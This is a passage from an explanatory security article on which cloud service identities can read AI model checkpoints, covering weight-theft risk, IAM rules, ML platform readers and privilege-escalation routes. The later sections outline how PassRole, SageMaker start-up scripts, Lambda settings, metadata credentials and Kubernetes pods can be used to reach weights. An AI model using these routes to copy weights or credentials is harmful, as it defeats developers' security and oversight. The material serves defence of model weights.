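# Machine-learning service identities that can read model checkpoints

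## What is a service identity, and why does it matter who can read a checkpoint?

A service identity is an account that belongs to a piece of software instead of a person. Cloud providers, which rent out computing and storage, use these accounts to decide what a running program may do, such as open certain files or start certain machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has roles, Google Cloud has service accounts, and Microsoft's Azure has managed identities and service principals, but they all do much the same job.

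AI developers depend on service identities because much of their software runs without a person operating it. Programs train models, test them and serve them to customers, and many of these programs have to open the files that hold the models. Anyone who copies those files has the model, so which programs can open them matters about as much as which employees can.

### Weights and checkpoints

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good, and the final weights are what the developer gets for the money it spends on training.

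Large AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) for running a finished model. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which RAND thought a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

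A customer who uses a model over the internet goes through its developer, which can log requests, refuse them or close the account. The developer can do none of this to a thief who runs a copy. The theft also leaves the original in place, and the owner cannot recall the copy. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

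A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model, including its weights. Developers save checkpoints during training mainly because hardware breaks. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the training job for Meta's Llama 3 stopped 466 times over 54 days, and 419 of those stops were unexpected failures. Training software saves its state at intervals, typically every few hundred steps according to *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, and restarts from the last good save. Recent saves may stay in the training machines' memory, but the copy that survives a power cut goes to remote storage, such as Amazon's S3 service, which stores files in containers called buckets. One training run leaves many copies in storage unless somebody deletes the old ones.

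A checkpoint from the middle of training is much bigger than the model. In the common set-up that Han and colleagues describe, each parameter (one learned number) takes 2 bytes as a working weight. The optimizer, the part of the training software that computes the adjustments, needs another 12: a 4-byte high-precision copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages. For a model of Φ parameters, that gives

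- weights alone: 2Φ bytes
- full training snapshot: 2Φ + 12Φ = 14Φ bytes

At 40 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the weights take up 80 gigabytes and the full snapshot 560. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) points out that a job cannot resume training properly without the optimizer's state, so it has to read the whole snapshot. A thief who only wants to run the model needs just the weights, which are one seventh of the data.

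Large training jobs spread the model over many processors, and each processor writes its own piece, or shard, of the checkpoint. This makes theft a little harder, because a usable copy requires all the weight shards from a single save.

### How a cloud system decides who may read a file

Cloud systems use the word principal for any person or program to which they can grant permissions. When a principal wants a file, it sends a request that names the action and the file and carries some circumstances, such as the time and the network address. The system first authenticates the principal (is this who it claims to be?) and then authorises the request (may it do this?). AWS's *How IAM works* gives the rules for the second step; IAM stands for identity and access management:

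1. The answer starts as no.
2. A policy that allows the action turns it into yes.
3. A policy that explicitly denies the action turns it back into no, whatever any other policy allows.

A company can also set limits across its whole organisation. These limits don't grant access, but any request must also fall within them.

An access policy can attach to an identity, listing what that principal may do, or to a storage bucket, listing who may do what to it. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account the system takes the union of the two, so permission from either is enough. (A principal from a different account needs permission from both.) The policy on a weight bucket, meaning a bucket that holds checkpoints, therefore may not show everyone who can read it. A role that the bucket's policy never mentions may still have read access through a policy of its own, so an investigator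 has to check every identity in the account.

A read policy is short. AWS's *Sample profile and role policies* contains one that, in plain words, comes to this:

Whoever has this policy can list the files in bucket 1, open any file and its stored versions, and see the tags on them.

A policy for a weight bucket could look exactly like this sample except for the bucket name. Policy authors can add conditions, for instance on dates or network addresses, but the sample has none, and it doesn't limit the purpose or quantity of reads. If a developer gives such a policy to an evaluation job that needs one checkpoint for one afternoon, the job can read every checkpoint in the bucket on any day until somebody changes the policy.

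Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* describes a service account as both a principal and a resource, so it can hold permission to read a bucket, and other principals can hold permission to use it. A user may have the right to attach the account to a new machine, or to impersonate it, which means to act temporarily with its permissions. Google warns that such a user can access everything the account can access. The effective readers of a checkpoint, those who can read it directly or through an identity they control, may therefore include people not named in any policy on the bucket.

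### How software proves who it is

A program has to authenticate with something it has stored or something it can fetch.

The older method is a long-lived key, a secret string that works until someone revokes it. The program has to read the key to use it, so people store it in a configuration file, a script or a notebook. AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* recommends temporary credentials wherever possible and reserves long-lived keys for exceptions, such as third-party tools that cannot use roles.

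With temporary credentials, an administrator or a scheduler instead starts a machine with a role attached. Code on that machine can then get the role's current credentials from the metadata service, which it reaches at a local address. On AWS, these are an access key, a secret key and a session token, with an expiry time. The system replaces them automatically and, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, makes the new set available at least five minutes before the old one expires. Amazon's programming libraries fetch the credentials automatically, so a researcher who opens a checkpoint from a notebook may never see them.

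This is an improvement because nobody has to paste a permanent secret into a file. But the credentials belong to the machine's role, and the metadata service does not by itself separate one program on the machine from another. The training script can get them, and so can a library it imports or an intruder who can run code on the machine. AWS also warns about software that makes web requests on a user's behalf, such as proxies, because an outsider may be able to direct it to the metadata address and read the reply. The three credential values also work elsewhere if someone copies them off the machine.

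Credential expiry only partly limits the damage. An intruder who stays on the machine can fetch the next set of credentials. One who leaves with a copy may still have time to download the weights before the credentials expire, since the 80 gigabytes in the example above take about eleven minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Security engineers call this general kind of credential a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving anything else. AWS's temporary credentials do not strictly fit this definition, because a program signs its requests with the secret key instead of sending the key, but a thief who has all three values can sign requests too. A bearer credential can also be a web link,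 as with Azure's shared access signatures (SAS tokens).

People's identities are easier to check than software's. If someone steals an employee's password, the system can still ask for a second factor, such as a code from a phone or a touch on a hardware key. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists three ways software differs: it cannot perform multifactor authentication, it needs to store its secrets somewhere, and its accounts often have no formal lifecycle. The missing lifecycle may matter as much as the other two. When an employee leaves, someone in personnel usually has the job of getting the account closed. When people stop using a script, nothing prompts anyone to close its account, so its permissions stay in place.

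Some checks used for human users also work for service identities. Microsoft lets customers block a service principal that requests a token from an unfamiliar network address or whose behaviour looks risky. Blocking is the only available response because there is no person to ask for more proof. The feature does not cover managed identities.

### Reading, listing, writing and decrypting

So far "access" has meant one thing. Cloud storage splits it into several rights, and an attacker gets something different from each.

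- Reading opens a file whose name the requester supplies. This is the right that a weight thief needs.
- Listing returns the names of the files in a bucket. It reveals no weights, but it gives a thief the inventory: which models exist, which saves are recent, how many shards make up a set. Without it, as AWS documents, a principal that asks S3 for a nonexistent file gets "access denied" instead of "not found", so a failed guess teaches the guesser little. The protection is modest where checkpoint names follow a pattern of step and shard numbers, because someone who also has the read right will open the file whenever a guess is correct.
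- Writing adds files or replaces them. It does not let an attacker copy a model. It does let an attacker put altered weights where a later job will load them. Deleting is a separate right again and allows plain sabotage.
- Decrypting is the right to use the key that protects an encrypted file.

Administrators often grant read and write access together. The example policy in AWS's *Allows read and write access to objects in an S3 Bucket* uses a wildcard that covers every action whose name ends in "Object", so a single line grants permission to read, write and delete. A job that only needs to save checkpoints could then read all of them too.

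The decrypt right needs explaining because "the checkpoints are encrypted" can mean two different things. Since January 2023, S3 has encrypted every new file by default with keys that S3 manages. This protects the files if someone steals a disk, but not from a principal with the read right, because S3 decrypts the file for that principal automatically. An answer on AWS's community forum, *How to make S3 bucket with CMK public?*, recommends this kind of encryption for files that anyone on the internet should be able to open.

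The other kind uses a key in AWS's separate key management service, which adds a second permission check. S3 encrypts each file with its own data key and stores an encrypted copy of that key alongside the file. When a principal requests the file, S3 sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which decrypts it only if the principal has the decrypt right on the master key. S3 then uses the data key to decrypt the file and delivers it. Without that right, the download fails. A developer can have a different team control the master key, so that one careless storage policy no longer exposes the weights.

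This arrangement is a little weaker for very large files such as checkpoints. Software usually uploads large files in parts, and AWS requires the decrypt right for these multipart uploads as well as for downloads. A training job that only writes checkpoints may therefore already hold the decrypt right, in which case only the missing read permission prevents that job's identity from reading the weights.

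### RAND's advice to developers

RAND based its 2024 recommendations on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and grouped the recommendations into five security levels by the strength of the attacker. Two recommendations directly concern who can read a checkpoint. RAND recommends that developers move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems, since many other protections depend on this and one forgotten copy with weaker security can undo an otherwise careful defence. It also recommends reducing the number of people with authorised access to withstand insiders and organised criminals.

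The experts disagreed about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND proposed easing the conflict by giving people narrower tools, arguing that most work with a model does not require flexible read access to the full weights. In a later report on trade secrets in AI research, RAND said weights have the advantage that a developer can gather them on secured servers, whereas research ideas spread through code, documents and conversation.

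The argument about numbers was about how many people can read the weights, and an access list may not include all of them. A developer could cut its list to twenty names and still run a shared notebook machine whose role can read the weight bucket. Everyone who can run code on that machine could then read the weights, even if they aren't on the list.

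## Which parts of a machine-learning platform need to read checkpoints?

Many programs handle a checkpoint after a training job writes it. The training job may need to reload it after a crash. Evaluation systems score it, experiment trackers may keep a copy, researchers open it in notebooks, and serving machines load it to answer customers. Some of these programs can't do their work without the file, but others need only the model's answers, which a different machine could send them.

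### The training job

A training job writes checkpoints regularly and seldom reads one. MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, puts a full checkpoint at 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, 912 gigabytes for 70 billion, 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion and 15 terabytes for a trillion. The optimizer's state, which a thief does not need to copy, takes up 13.2 of those 15 terabytes. A table of the same benchmark from OpenSFS (2026), a storage-software association, lists 18 terabytes for the largest model.

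Published saving intervals range from minutes to hours:

- Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster of 504 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) that trained Solar Open, a model of 102 billion parameters. For most of the run it saved about 1.3 terabytes every 2 hours 14 minutes.
- Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching The Old Dog New Tricks*, describe five large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Their checkpoints took up 1 to 10 terabytes. The jobs saved every 200 or 500 steps, which works out at between 28 minutes and two hours.
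- *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives 48 minutes for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters.
- VAST Data, a storage company, measured 40 minutes in a run with 800 billion parameters.
- Lockwood, in *A Demand-Side Approach to Modeling Data Path Requirements for Training*, used VAST Data's records of 931 training jobs and found a median of 10 minutes.

In theory the interval should follow from the failure rate. *Every Activation Boosted* gives a formula for the minutes a job loses each day if it saves every s minutes:

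loss = 1440·C/s + F·s/2

C is the number of minutes one save takes, F is the number of failures per day, and 1440 is the number of minutes in a day. The term with C is the time spent saving, and the term with F is the work lost to failures, which come on average halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(2880·C/F). On Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and a run failed every 56 hours, so the ideal interval was 45 minutes, a third of the interval actually used. Lockwood could not explain most of the variation between jobs either, and concluded that users seem to pick their intervals arbitrarily.

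Frequent saves leave many copies in storage. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints. Lablup counted 523 saves in that period. The added storage could hold nearly 400 saves of 1.3 terabytes each, so most of the 523 were probably still stored at the end.

A training job reads its checkpoint when it starts. Lockwood lined up 733 restarts and found one burst of reads at the beginning, followed by regular bursts of writes. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average. With a failure every 56 hours, the job would use its read permission about 1% of the time. But it needs that permission at unpredictable times, often when nobody is watching. When a run on this cluster failed with automatic retry on, the next attempt typically started 11 minutes later.

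Larger clusters fail more often. SNIA (2026), a storage-industry association, models 50 to 60 failures a day for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A job using all of them would have to reload a checkpoint about every half hour.

A restarted training job needs to read only the latest complete checkpoint of its own run, including the optimizer's state. Not every machine in the job has to fetch it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, a developer of coding models, describes training several identical replicas of a model in parallel. After a crash, only one replica reads the checkpoint from S3, and it passes the weights to the others over the internal network. The machines in the other replicas could in principle do without read permission, although it is simpler to give every machine in a job the same role.

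Later training jobs need checkpoints from earlier ones. Poolside started its long-context training, which teaches the model to handle longer documents, from the last checkpoint of the previous stage. It then averaged the 10 most recent checkpoints to get its final base model. It also points out that researchers can branch several short runs off one mid-training checkpoint to compare mixes of training data. Each of these jobs needs between one and ten checkpoints, which someone could list in advance.

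### Evaluation, conversion and serving

Developers test a model while it is still training because the training statistics can look healthy while the model is losing abilities. At ByteDance, Chen and colleagues report, this happens on separate evaluation clusters, often in other datacentres, where older and cheaper hardware is good enough. In each cycle the evaluation system

1. loads the latest checkpoint,
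2. merges its shards into a standard format,
3. runs the model on a set of benchmarks, and
4. writes the scores back to storage.

If the scores are bad enough, the developers may roll the training run back to an earlier checkpoint, which is one reason to keep old ones.

The merged copy is more convenient for a thief than the original. It has no shards to collect and is ready to run.

In an evaluation system, the part that runs the model must read the weights, but the part that sends it questions and marks the answers doesn't need to. Poolside schedules evaluations automatically for every training experiment and runs the models on the same serving library that it uses for customers, so the marking software only has to send requests to a model server. If a developer instead runs both parts in one job under one service identity, any benchmark code downloaded from outside also has permission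 to read the weights.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes a more limited arrangement. For each training step that Cursor evaluates, its software reserves a temporary deployment, moves GPUs to it and copies over that step's checkpoint.

Conversion jobs need to read the weights themselves. The most common conversion is probably quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller machines. Poolside made three quantized versions of its smaller model. Some attempts lost too much quality, and for one format Poolside had to train the compressed model to imitate the original. A conversion job may therefore read the same finished weights several times before a release, but it doesn't need checkpoints from unfinished runs or optimizer states. Its output is another copy to protect, and a 4-bit copy can be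 as little as a quarter the size of a 16-bit one, which makes it quicker to steal.

Serving machines load a released model into memory when they start and don't need the file again until they restart or change models. Changes can be frequent, because some services offer more models than fit in GPU memory and swap them in and out as requests arrive (Gossman et al., 2025). Poolside's software can start a new model deployment in seconds. A fleet that changes models this often needs read permission at any hour, but only for the models it serves, and its customers never need access to the files.

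Backup and replication software reads the most, since it copies everything its rules cover. ByteDance's storage system, for example, copies checkpoints to the evaluation datacentres before evaluation jobs request them. Such software never runs the model, so it could copy checkpoints without the key if the training job encrypted them before uploading them. With the server-side encryption described earlier, however, a backup program that downloads files from S3 needs permission to decrypt them.

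Researchers are the least predictable readers. Those studying a model's internal workings need its weights, perhaps for several versions, while anyone who wants to see how it handles a few prompts could use an endpoint, a network address that returns the model's answers. Both may load the checkpoint in a notebook because that is the quickest way to start. The notebook's execution role then determines which other checkpoints they can open, and on a managed platform that role may be a default with broad access.

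AI agents now do some of this work too. Poolside uses them to design and run experiments, debug problems and analyse results, and gives them access to the full history of its research, including the stored outputs. If those outputs include checkpoints, the agents can in effect read them.

### Two designs for an experiment tracker

An experiment tracker is a shared server where a team records the settings, scores over time and output files of its training runs. Two widely used trackers, MLflow and Weights & Biases (W&B), call these output files artifacts. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* gives model weights as its first example of an artifact, and W&B lists model checkpoints among the artifacts it stores.

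A tracker can keep a record of a checkpoint without access to its weights. With W&B's reference artifacts, W&B stores only facts about a file, such as its size and a checksum (a short code that changes if the contents do). The tracker can still show which run produced the checkpoint and which later runs used it. It needs more access only because people want to upload and download files through it, and there are two ways to arrange that.

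#### The server uses its own identity

By default, when a researcher requests a file from MLflow's tracking server, the server fetches it using a role that an administrator has given it to read the storage bucket. MLflow warns that this setup gives users access to all artifacts the server can reach.

Suppose twenty researchers each work on a different project and need only that project's checkpoints. The server must be able to read the checkpoints of all twenty projects, because any of the researchers may call on it. In MLflow's default set-up, every researcher can then read all of them too, and an intruder who takes over the server or steals its credentials can do the same. The bucket's own log does little to show who read a checkpoint, since every request comes from the server.

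This design still has some advantages. Nobody has to keep cloud credentials on a laptop, and administrators can secure and audit one server instead of many clients. MLflow recommends it for roughly these reasons.

In W&B's variant, the server signs a temporary link (a presigned URL) that the researcher's computer uses to download the file directly from the bucket. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, the link carries the credentials of the principal that created it, which here is the W&B server. W&B's *Access BYOB using pre-signed URLs* (BYOB stands for "bring your own bucket") says that read links expire after an hour and write links after 24 hours. Each link also contains the name of the user who requested it, which makes the storage log more useful.

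W&B also checks which team a user belongs to before it signs a link, but how well this separates teams depends on how administrators set up the buckets. In W&B's example, a team called Kappa uses the organisation's general bucket and a team called Omega has its own. Omega can open Kappa's files, but Kappa can't open Omega's. To protect Kappa's files, an administrator has to give Kappa a separate bucket too.

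Team limits restrict what each user can access, but the server's identity must still have access to every team's bucket. It also needs more than read access. For buckets at the cloud provider CoreWeave, W&B asks for permission to read, write, delete and list. On Azure, it asks for a role covering the whole storage account, which may hold containers that W&B doesn't use.

#### Each user's own credentials

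In the other design, the tracker gives the researcher's software the file's location, and the software downloads it with the researcher's own cloud credentials. MLflow works this way if an administrator switches off its file-serving feature, and W&B does for reference artifacts. The cloud provider then applies its usual permission check to each person or job. A researcher without permission for a checkpoint can see its entry in the tracker but can't download it, and the storage log shows which identity read each checkpoint.

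With direct storage access, every laptop, notebook and training job needs its own storage credentials. MLflow's documentation says this may not be good practice for access control, and suggests it mainly for teams that want to avoid the delay of sending large files through the server. Whether direct access is safer probably depends on how a company issues those credentials. Temporary credentials limited to one project would be safer than a shared server role, but giving everyone a copy of the same long-lived key would be less safe.

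A deployment can also combine the two designs unintentionally. Since version 3.15.0, MLflow's web interface has downloaded S3 files through links signed by the tracking server, even where the rest of the software uses each user's own credentials. These links expire after five minutes by default and work only if the server has read permission on the bucket. An administrator who chose individual credentials to prevent the server from reading the weights should therefore check what the server's role can read.

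MLflow also keeps a run's files when a user deletes the run, so that someone can restore it. Until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command, the files stay in storage and the server can read checkpoints that the team may think are gone.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a batch of tasks, such as fixing software bugs, and a program scores the results. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The updated model attempts the next batch, so the machines that generate the attempts repeatedly need new weights.

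Training and generation sometimes share machines. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes set-ups in which they take turns on the same GPUs, so the weights usually stay on the machine. But *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes over 70% of the elapsed time and suits different hardware. Many developers therefore give generation separate machines, and the weights then have to be sent there after nearly every update.

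New weights can travel directly from GPU to GPU. Poolside sends them this way after every two updates, without putting them in storage. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports sending about 260 gigabytes to six groups of generating GPUs after every update, which took 15 to 18 seconds. The network transfer took less than a second per receiving machine, and the rest of the time was spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. *fabric-lib* (2025) used a specially planned transfer to move a trillion-parameter model from 256 training GPUs to 128 generating GPUs in 1.3 seconds. Other software can take tens or hundreds of seconds.

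When weights are transferred directly to the generating machines, those machines do not need permission to read the weight bucket. But they hold the complete model in memory, so anyone who controls one of them may be able to copy the model. A review of storage permissions would miss these machines.

Direct transfer is harder when the machines are far apart, so developers often send the weights through cloud storage instead. Full copies are slow over long distances. Jiang and colleagues measured 12.5 minutes for a 247-gigabyte checkpoint between two AWS regions (groups of datacentres), and 87.5 minutes for a model with a trillion parameters. Most of the copy is redundant, because models usually store weights as 16-bit numbers and one update is often too small to change a number after rounding. In six models they examined, only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored values changed per update. Sending only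 the changes was 12 to 40 times faster than sending a full checkpoint, even in tests where 3% or 5% of the values changed.

When Cursor trained Composer 2, its trainer uploaded compressed weight changes to a shared S3 bucket at every step, a few gigabytes for a model of about a trillion parameters. Inference clusters in the US and Europe, run with a partner company, Fireworks AI, each downloaded the changes and rebuilt the weights. The clusters' identities must have been able to read the bucket throughout the training run.

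A file of changes can only be used with the version before it. A reader with access to one full version and all the later changes can rebuild the current model. A thief who has already copied one full version would need only a few more gigabytes per training step to keep the copy current.

Systems of this kind also keep old versions, so that a machine that falls behind can catch up. *PULSESync*, the system in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), retains the last 10 full checkpoints and the last 100 sets of changes. For a model of 7 billion parameters, that comes to

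10 × 14 GB + 100 × 0.108 GB ≈ 151 GB

One read permission on that storage would cover about a hundred recent versions of the model.

### Continuous and occasional needs

The table lists the access each reader needs, which is often much less than developers grant. The entries for notebooks and backups are estimates because their needs depend heavily on the developer.

| Reader | What it must read | How often and for how long | File or answers? |
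|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted training job | Latest full save of its own run | At each start; about half an hour at Lablup | File, with optimizer state |
| Next training stage | One save from an earlier run | Once, at the start | File |
| Checkpoint averaging | Several saves from one run (10 at Poolside) | Once per base model | File |
| Evaluation | Latest save of one run | On a schedule during training, while the model loads | File for the model server, answers for the marking software |
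| Experiment tracker | No weights for record-keeping; any stored file if it handles downloads | Whenever a user asks | Neither for record-keeping |
| Notebook | Usually one file or a few | Irregularly, for minutes or hours | Depends on the research |
| Quantization | Finished weights of one model | A few times per release | File |
| Serving | Released models only | Whenever a machine starts or changes models | File for the server, answers for customers |
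| Generation in reinforcement learning, through storage | Every new version from one run | At every update, for the whole run | File |
| Generation in reinforcement learning, direct transfer | Nothing from storage | At every update or two | Weights, sent by the trainer |
| Backup and replication | Everything its rules cover | After each save | File, but not necessarily in readable form |

Only a few of these needs are continuous. Generating machines that get their weights through storage read checkpoints throughout a run, and replication software reads them after every save. Restarts and serving involve short reads, but these can happen at any moment, with no person there to approve them. These identities need standing permission, but only for one run or a handful of released models. Backup is the exception and needs access to the whole bucket, because its purpose is to cover everything.

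The other needs are occasional, arising when someone decides to start a new training stage, average checkpoints, quantize a model or open one in a notebook. That person usually knows which files the job will need, so permission to read those files for a few hours would be enough.

A standing grant is easier because an administrator writes one policy for a shared role, and nobody has to ask again when the next experiment needs a different checkpoint. But a role that somebody uses for two hours a month to quantize models keeps its access for the other 700 or so hours.

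Evaluation recurs throughout a training run, but it follows a schedule, so its need for read access is closer to occasional than constant. ByteDance's storage system already uses that schedule to predict which checkpoint an evaluation cluster will need and copies it there in advance. A developer could use the same schedule to grant read access to only that checkpoint shortly before the evaluation and revoke it afterwards.

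## How does one read permission open many routes to the weights?

An administrator may let only one role read a weight bucket, but other permissions decide who can use that role. Someone with no storage permission can still get the weights by making the role do the reading, or by obtaining credentials that the cloud system accepts as the role's. There are five main ways to do this:

- attach the role to a new job
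- change the code or start-up settings of something that already runs under the role
- copy the role's temporary credentials from a machine
- control the machine or cluster on which the role's programs run
- obtain the key that signs the role's tokens

In Amazon SageMaker AI, AWS's managed platform for machine learning, for example, notebooks, training jobs and model servers all run under execution roles. When a training job reads from S3, SageMaker uses the execution role named in the request, according to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*. It does not use the storage permissions of the person who started the job.

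### Passing the role to a new job

Suppose a company has an evaluation role that can read its weight bucket, and a researcher who can start SageMaker jobs but can't read the bucket. The researcher writes a short program that copies files, then starts a job to run it and names the evaluation role as the job's execution role. The job can read any checkpoint the evaluation role can, and it can save a copy where the researcher can open it.

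AWS has a permission called PassRole to prevent this. When a request names a role, the service checks whether the person making the request may pass that role. In AWS's example, a user called Alice may not use S3 but could have a service use it for her if she can pass the right role. An administrator can limit PassRole to particular roles and services. Roles can be passed only within one AWS account, so a developer can make this route harder by keeping the roles that read weights in a separate account from the researchers.

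On SageMaker, these limits are easy to set too loosely. AWS lists 17 kinds of SageMaker request that can pass a role, including requests to create notebooks, training jobs and models. It also gives every execution role the same trust policy, which is the part of a role that states who may take it on. This policy names SageMaker as a whole, so it doesn't stop someone from giving a notebook a role meant for evaluation jobs.

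AWS's sample policy for a notebook that launches jobs goes further and lets the notebook pass any role in the account to SageMaker. A tighter version from AWS restricts the notebook to particular files in S3 but still lets it pass any role. Code in such a notebook can't read the weight bucket directly, but it can start a job under a role that can. Elsewhere AWS recommends against granting unrestricted permission to pass roles in most cases, because it can lead to unintended privilege escalation (gaining permissions that nobody meant to grant). The sample policy allows roles to be passed only to SageMaker, but that limit helps little if the roles that can read the weights are SageMaker roles.

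Passing a role leaves no log entry of its own because PassRole is a permission, not an action. To find the role, an investigator has to check the log entry for the request that created the job. Elastic, which makes search and security software, has a detection rule called *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* that raises an alert when a principal uses an execution role it has not used in the previous seven days.

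### Changing what already runs under the role

For most AWS services, someone passes a role to the service once, during set-up. The service then assumes the role whenever it needs to, and AWS does not repeat the PassRole check. The program that runs under the role may change many times after set-up.

Daniel Grzelak, a researcher at the cloud security company Plerion, worked out what this means for SageMaker notebooks. A notebook machine can have a "lifecycle configuration", which is a set of scripts that run when someone creates or starts the machine. As Grzelak (2025), in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, describes it, a person who may not pass the notebook's role can still use it in four steps:

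1. Stop the existing notebook machine.
2. Write a new start-up script.
3. Attach the script to the machine.
4. Start the machine again.

The script then runs with the notebook's execution role. Grzelak's demonstration script only retrieved its AWS identity and sent it to an outside address, but a script running with the same role could read a weight bucket. The request in step 3 is one of the 17 that can pass a role, but AWS makes the check only when such a request sets a role. This request changes only the script, so AWS doesn't make the check.

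Grzelak had found the same weakness in 2016 in EC2, AWS's service for renting machines, and thinks it also affects SageMaker Studio, the platform's newer workspace. He doubts it counts as a vulnerability and calls it an unfortunate side effect of how the platform works.

AWS warns in *Control root access to a SageMaker notebook instance* that anyone who can create or modify these scripts and manage notebook machines can run code with the execution role's credentials. The scripts always run as root, which has full control of the machine, even if an administrator has disabled root access for the notebook's users. AWS advises giving this permission only to trusted administrators.

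The gap extends beyond notebooks to AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs called functions. Many security teams guard the permission to change a function's code but treat the permission to change its settings, such as memory limits, as low-risk. In *"But without PassRole it should be fine", Lambda edition*, Grzelak (2026) gave a test attacker only the settings permission, and two of the three methods he tried worked. Both used the settings to attach an add-on package that Lambda ran before the function's own code. The package copied the role's credentials to outside storage, while the function kept returning its normal answer.

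Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), a catalogue of escalation routes in AWS, has a separate category for routes through existing resources, which don't require PassRole. An access review that checks only for PassRole would miss these routes. They are probably common on machine-learning platforms, because many people need to edit training scripts, evaluation code and start-up settings for their ordinary work.

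Sometimes an attacker can change what runs under a role just by replacing a file. SageMaker's Python toolkit stores code and models in S3, and later jobs load them. The toolkit signs the files with a secret key so that a job can reject any that someone has altered. In 2026 AWS disclosed three times that people who should not have had this key could read it:

- In February, the key appeared in the descriptions of training jobs, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. Amazon rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10 for severity.
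- In May, AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) reported that the key also appeared in the descriptions of models and endpoints, including in versions with February's fix. Another component loaded model files without checking them at all.
- In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) reported the key in the definitions of pipelines, which are sequences of jobs.

The September flaw let anyone with permission to view a pipeline copy the key from its definition. If they could also overwrite the pipeline's files in S3, they could replace its code, sign the replacement with that key and have it run under another user's role. Neither permission covers the weights, but together they could give access to every checkpoint that the other user's pipeline could read.

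AWS has fixed all three. In the newest line of the toolkit, the pipeline definition now holds a key that can check signatures but can't make them. Customers also have to update old pipelines and rebuild old models, because upgrading the toolkit does not remove keys already stored in them. Aqua Security points out more generally that a role with full access to S3 can tamper with other AWS services that depend on files there.

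### Taking the role's temporary credentials

Anyone who can run code in a notebook can get its execution role's temporary credentials from the metadata service without changing the notebook's settings. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* shows a notebook with a default role downloading files that belonged to a different SageMaker domain, which is a separate group of users and their workspaces.

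Shared roles open this route to more users. In SageMaker Studio, private spaces run under their owner's role, while all shared spaces in a domain run under a single default role. If one project in a shared space needs a checkpoint and an administrator gives that role access to it, every shared space in the domain gets access too.

Notebook users also have root access by default, which AWS says data scientists often need to install and test packages. An administrator can switch it off, but Security Risk Advisors' *Privilege Escalation in AWS and GCP Machine Learning Instances* (2024) found that users on both AWS and Google Cloud could get it back because of mistakes in the companies' machine templates. Both companies have since fixed this. Removing root access protects the machine's own files but does little to protect the weights, because the notebook still needs the role's credentials to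 work and its users can still reach those credentials.

Encryption with a separately managed key does not help much, because AWS tells customers to add the decrypt right to an execution role that reads encrypted input. Someone who gains the role gets both the right to read the input and the right to decrypt it.

### Controlling the node or the cluster

AWS runs the machines behind SageMaker notebooks and ordinary training jobs, and customers have no access to them. A developer with its own cluster has to protect the machines itself. Many developers use Kubernetes, open-source software that distributes programs over a cluster. In Kubernetes, each machine is a node and each running unit of software is a pod. Kubernetes divides the cluster into namespaces and has its own service accounts, which a developer can link to cloud roles so that pods can read cloud storage.

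In Kubernetes, anyone who can start programs also has something close to the right to pass roles. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace implicitly gets the access of every service account in it, because a pod can run as any of them. If researchers run their experiments in the same namespace as the evaluation system, they can start a pod under the evaluation system's account. The guide advises using separate namespaces for different levels of trust and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

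Control of a node gives access to more than one account. A pod with special privileges can take over the node it runs on, then read other pods' data and misuse the credentials of the node's own software. One Kubernetes permission appears to grant only read access to information about a node, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod there, and these commands bypass the cluster's audit log.

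Kubernetes recommends keeping powerful pods away from untrusted ones. For a developer, this would mean not running experimental code on a machine that also serves an unreleased model, because that machine holds the model's weights in memory.

### Obtaining the key that signs tokens

A Kubernetes service account proves its identity with a token, a short text that names the account and carries the cluster's digital signature. The cluster signs the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

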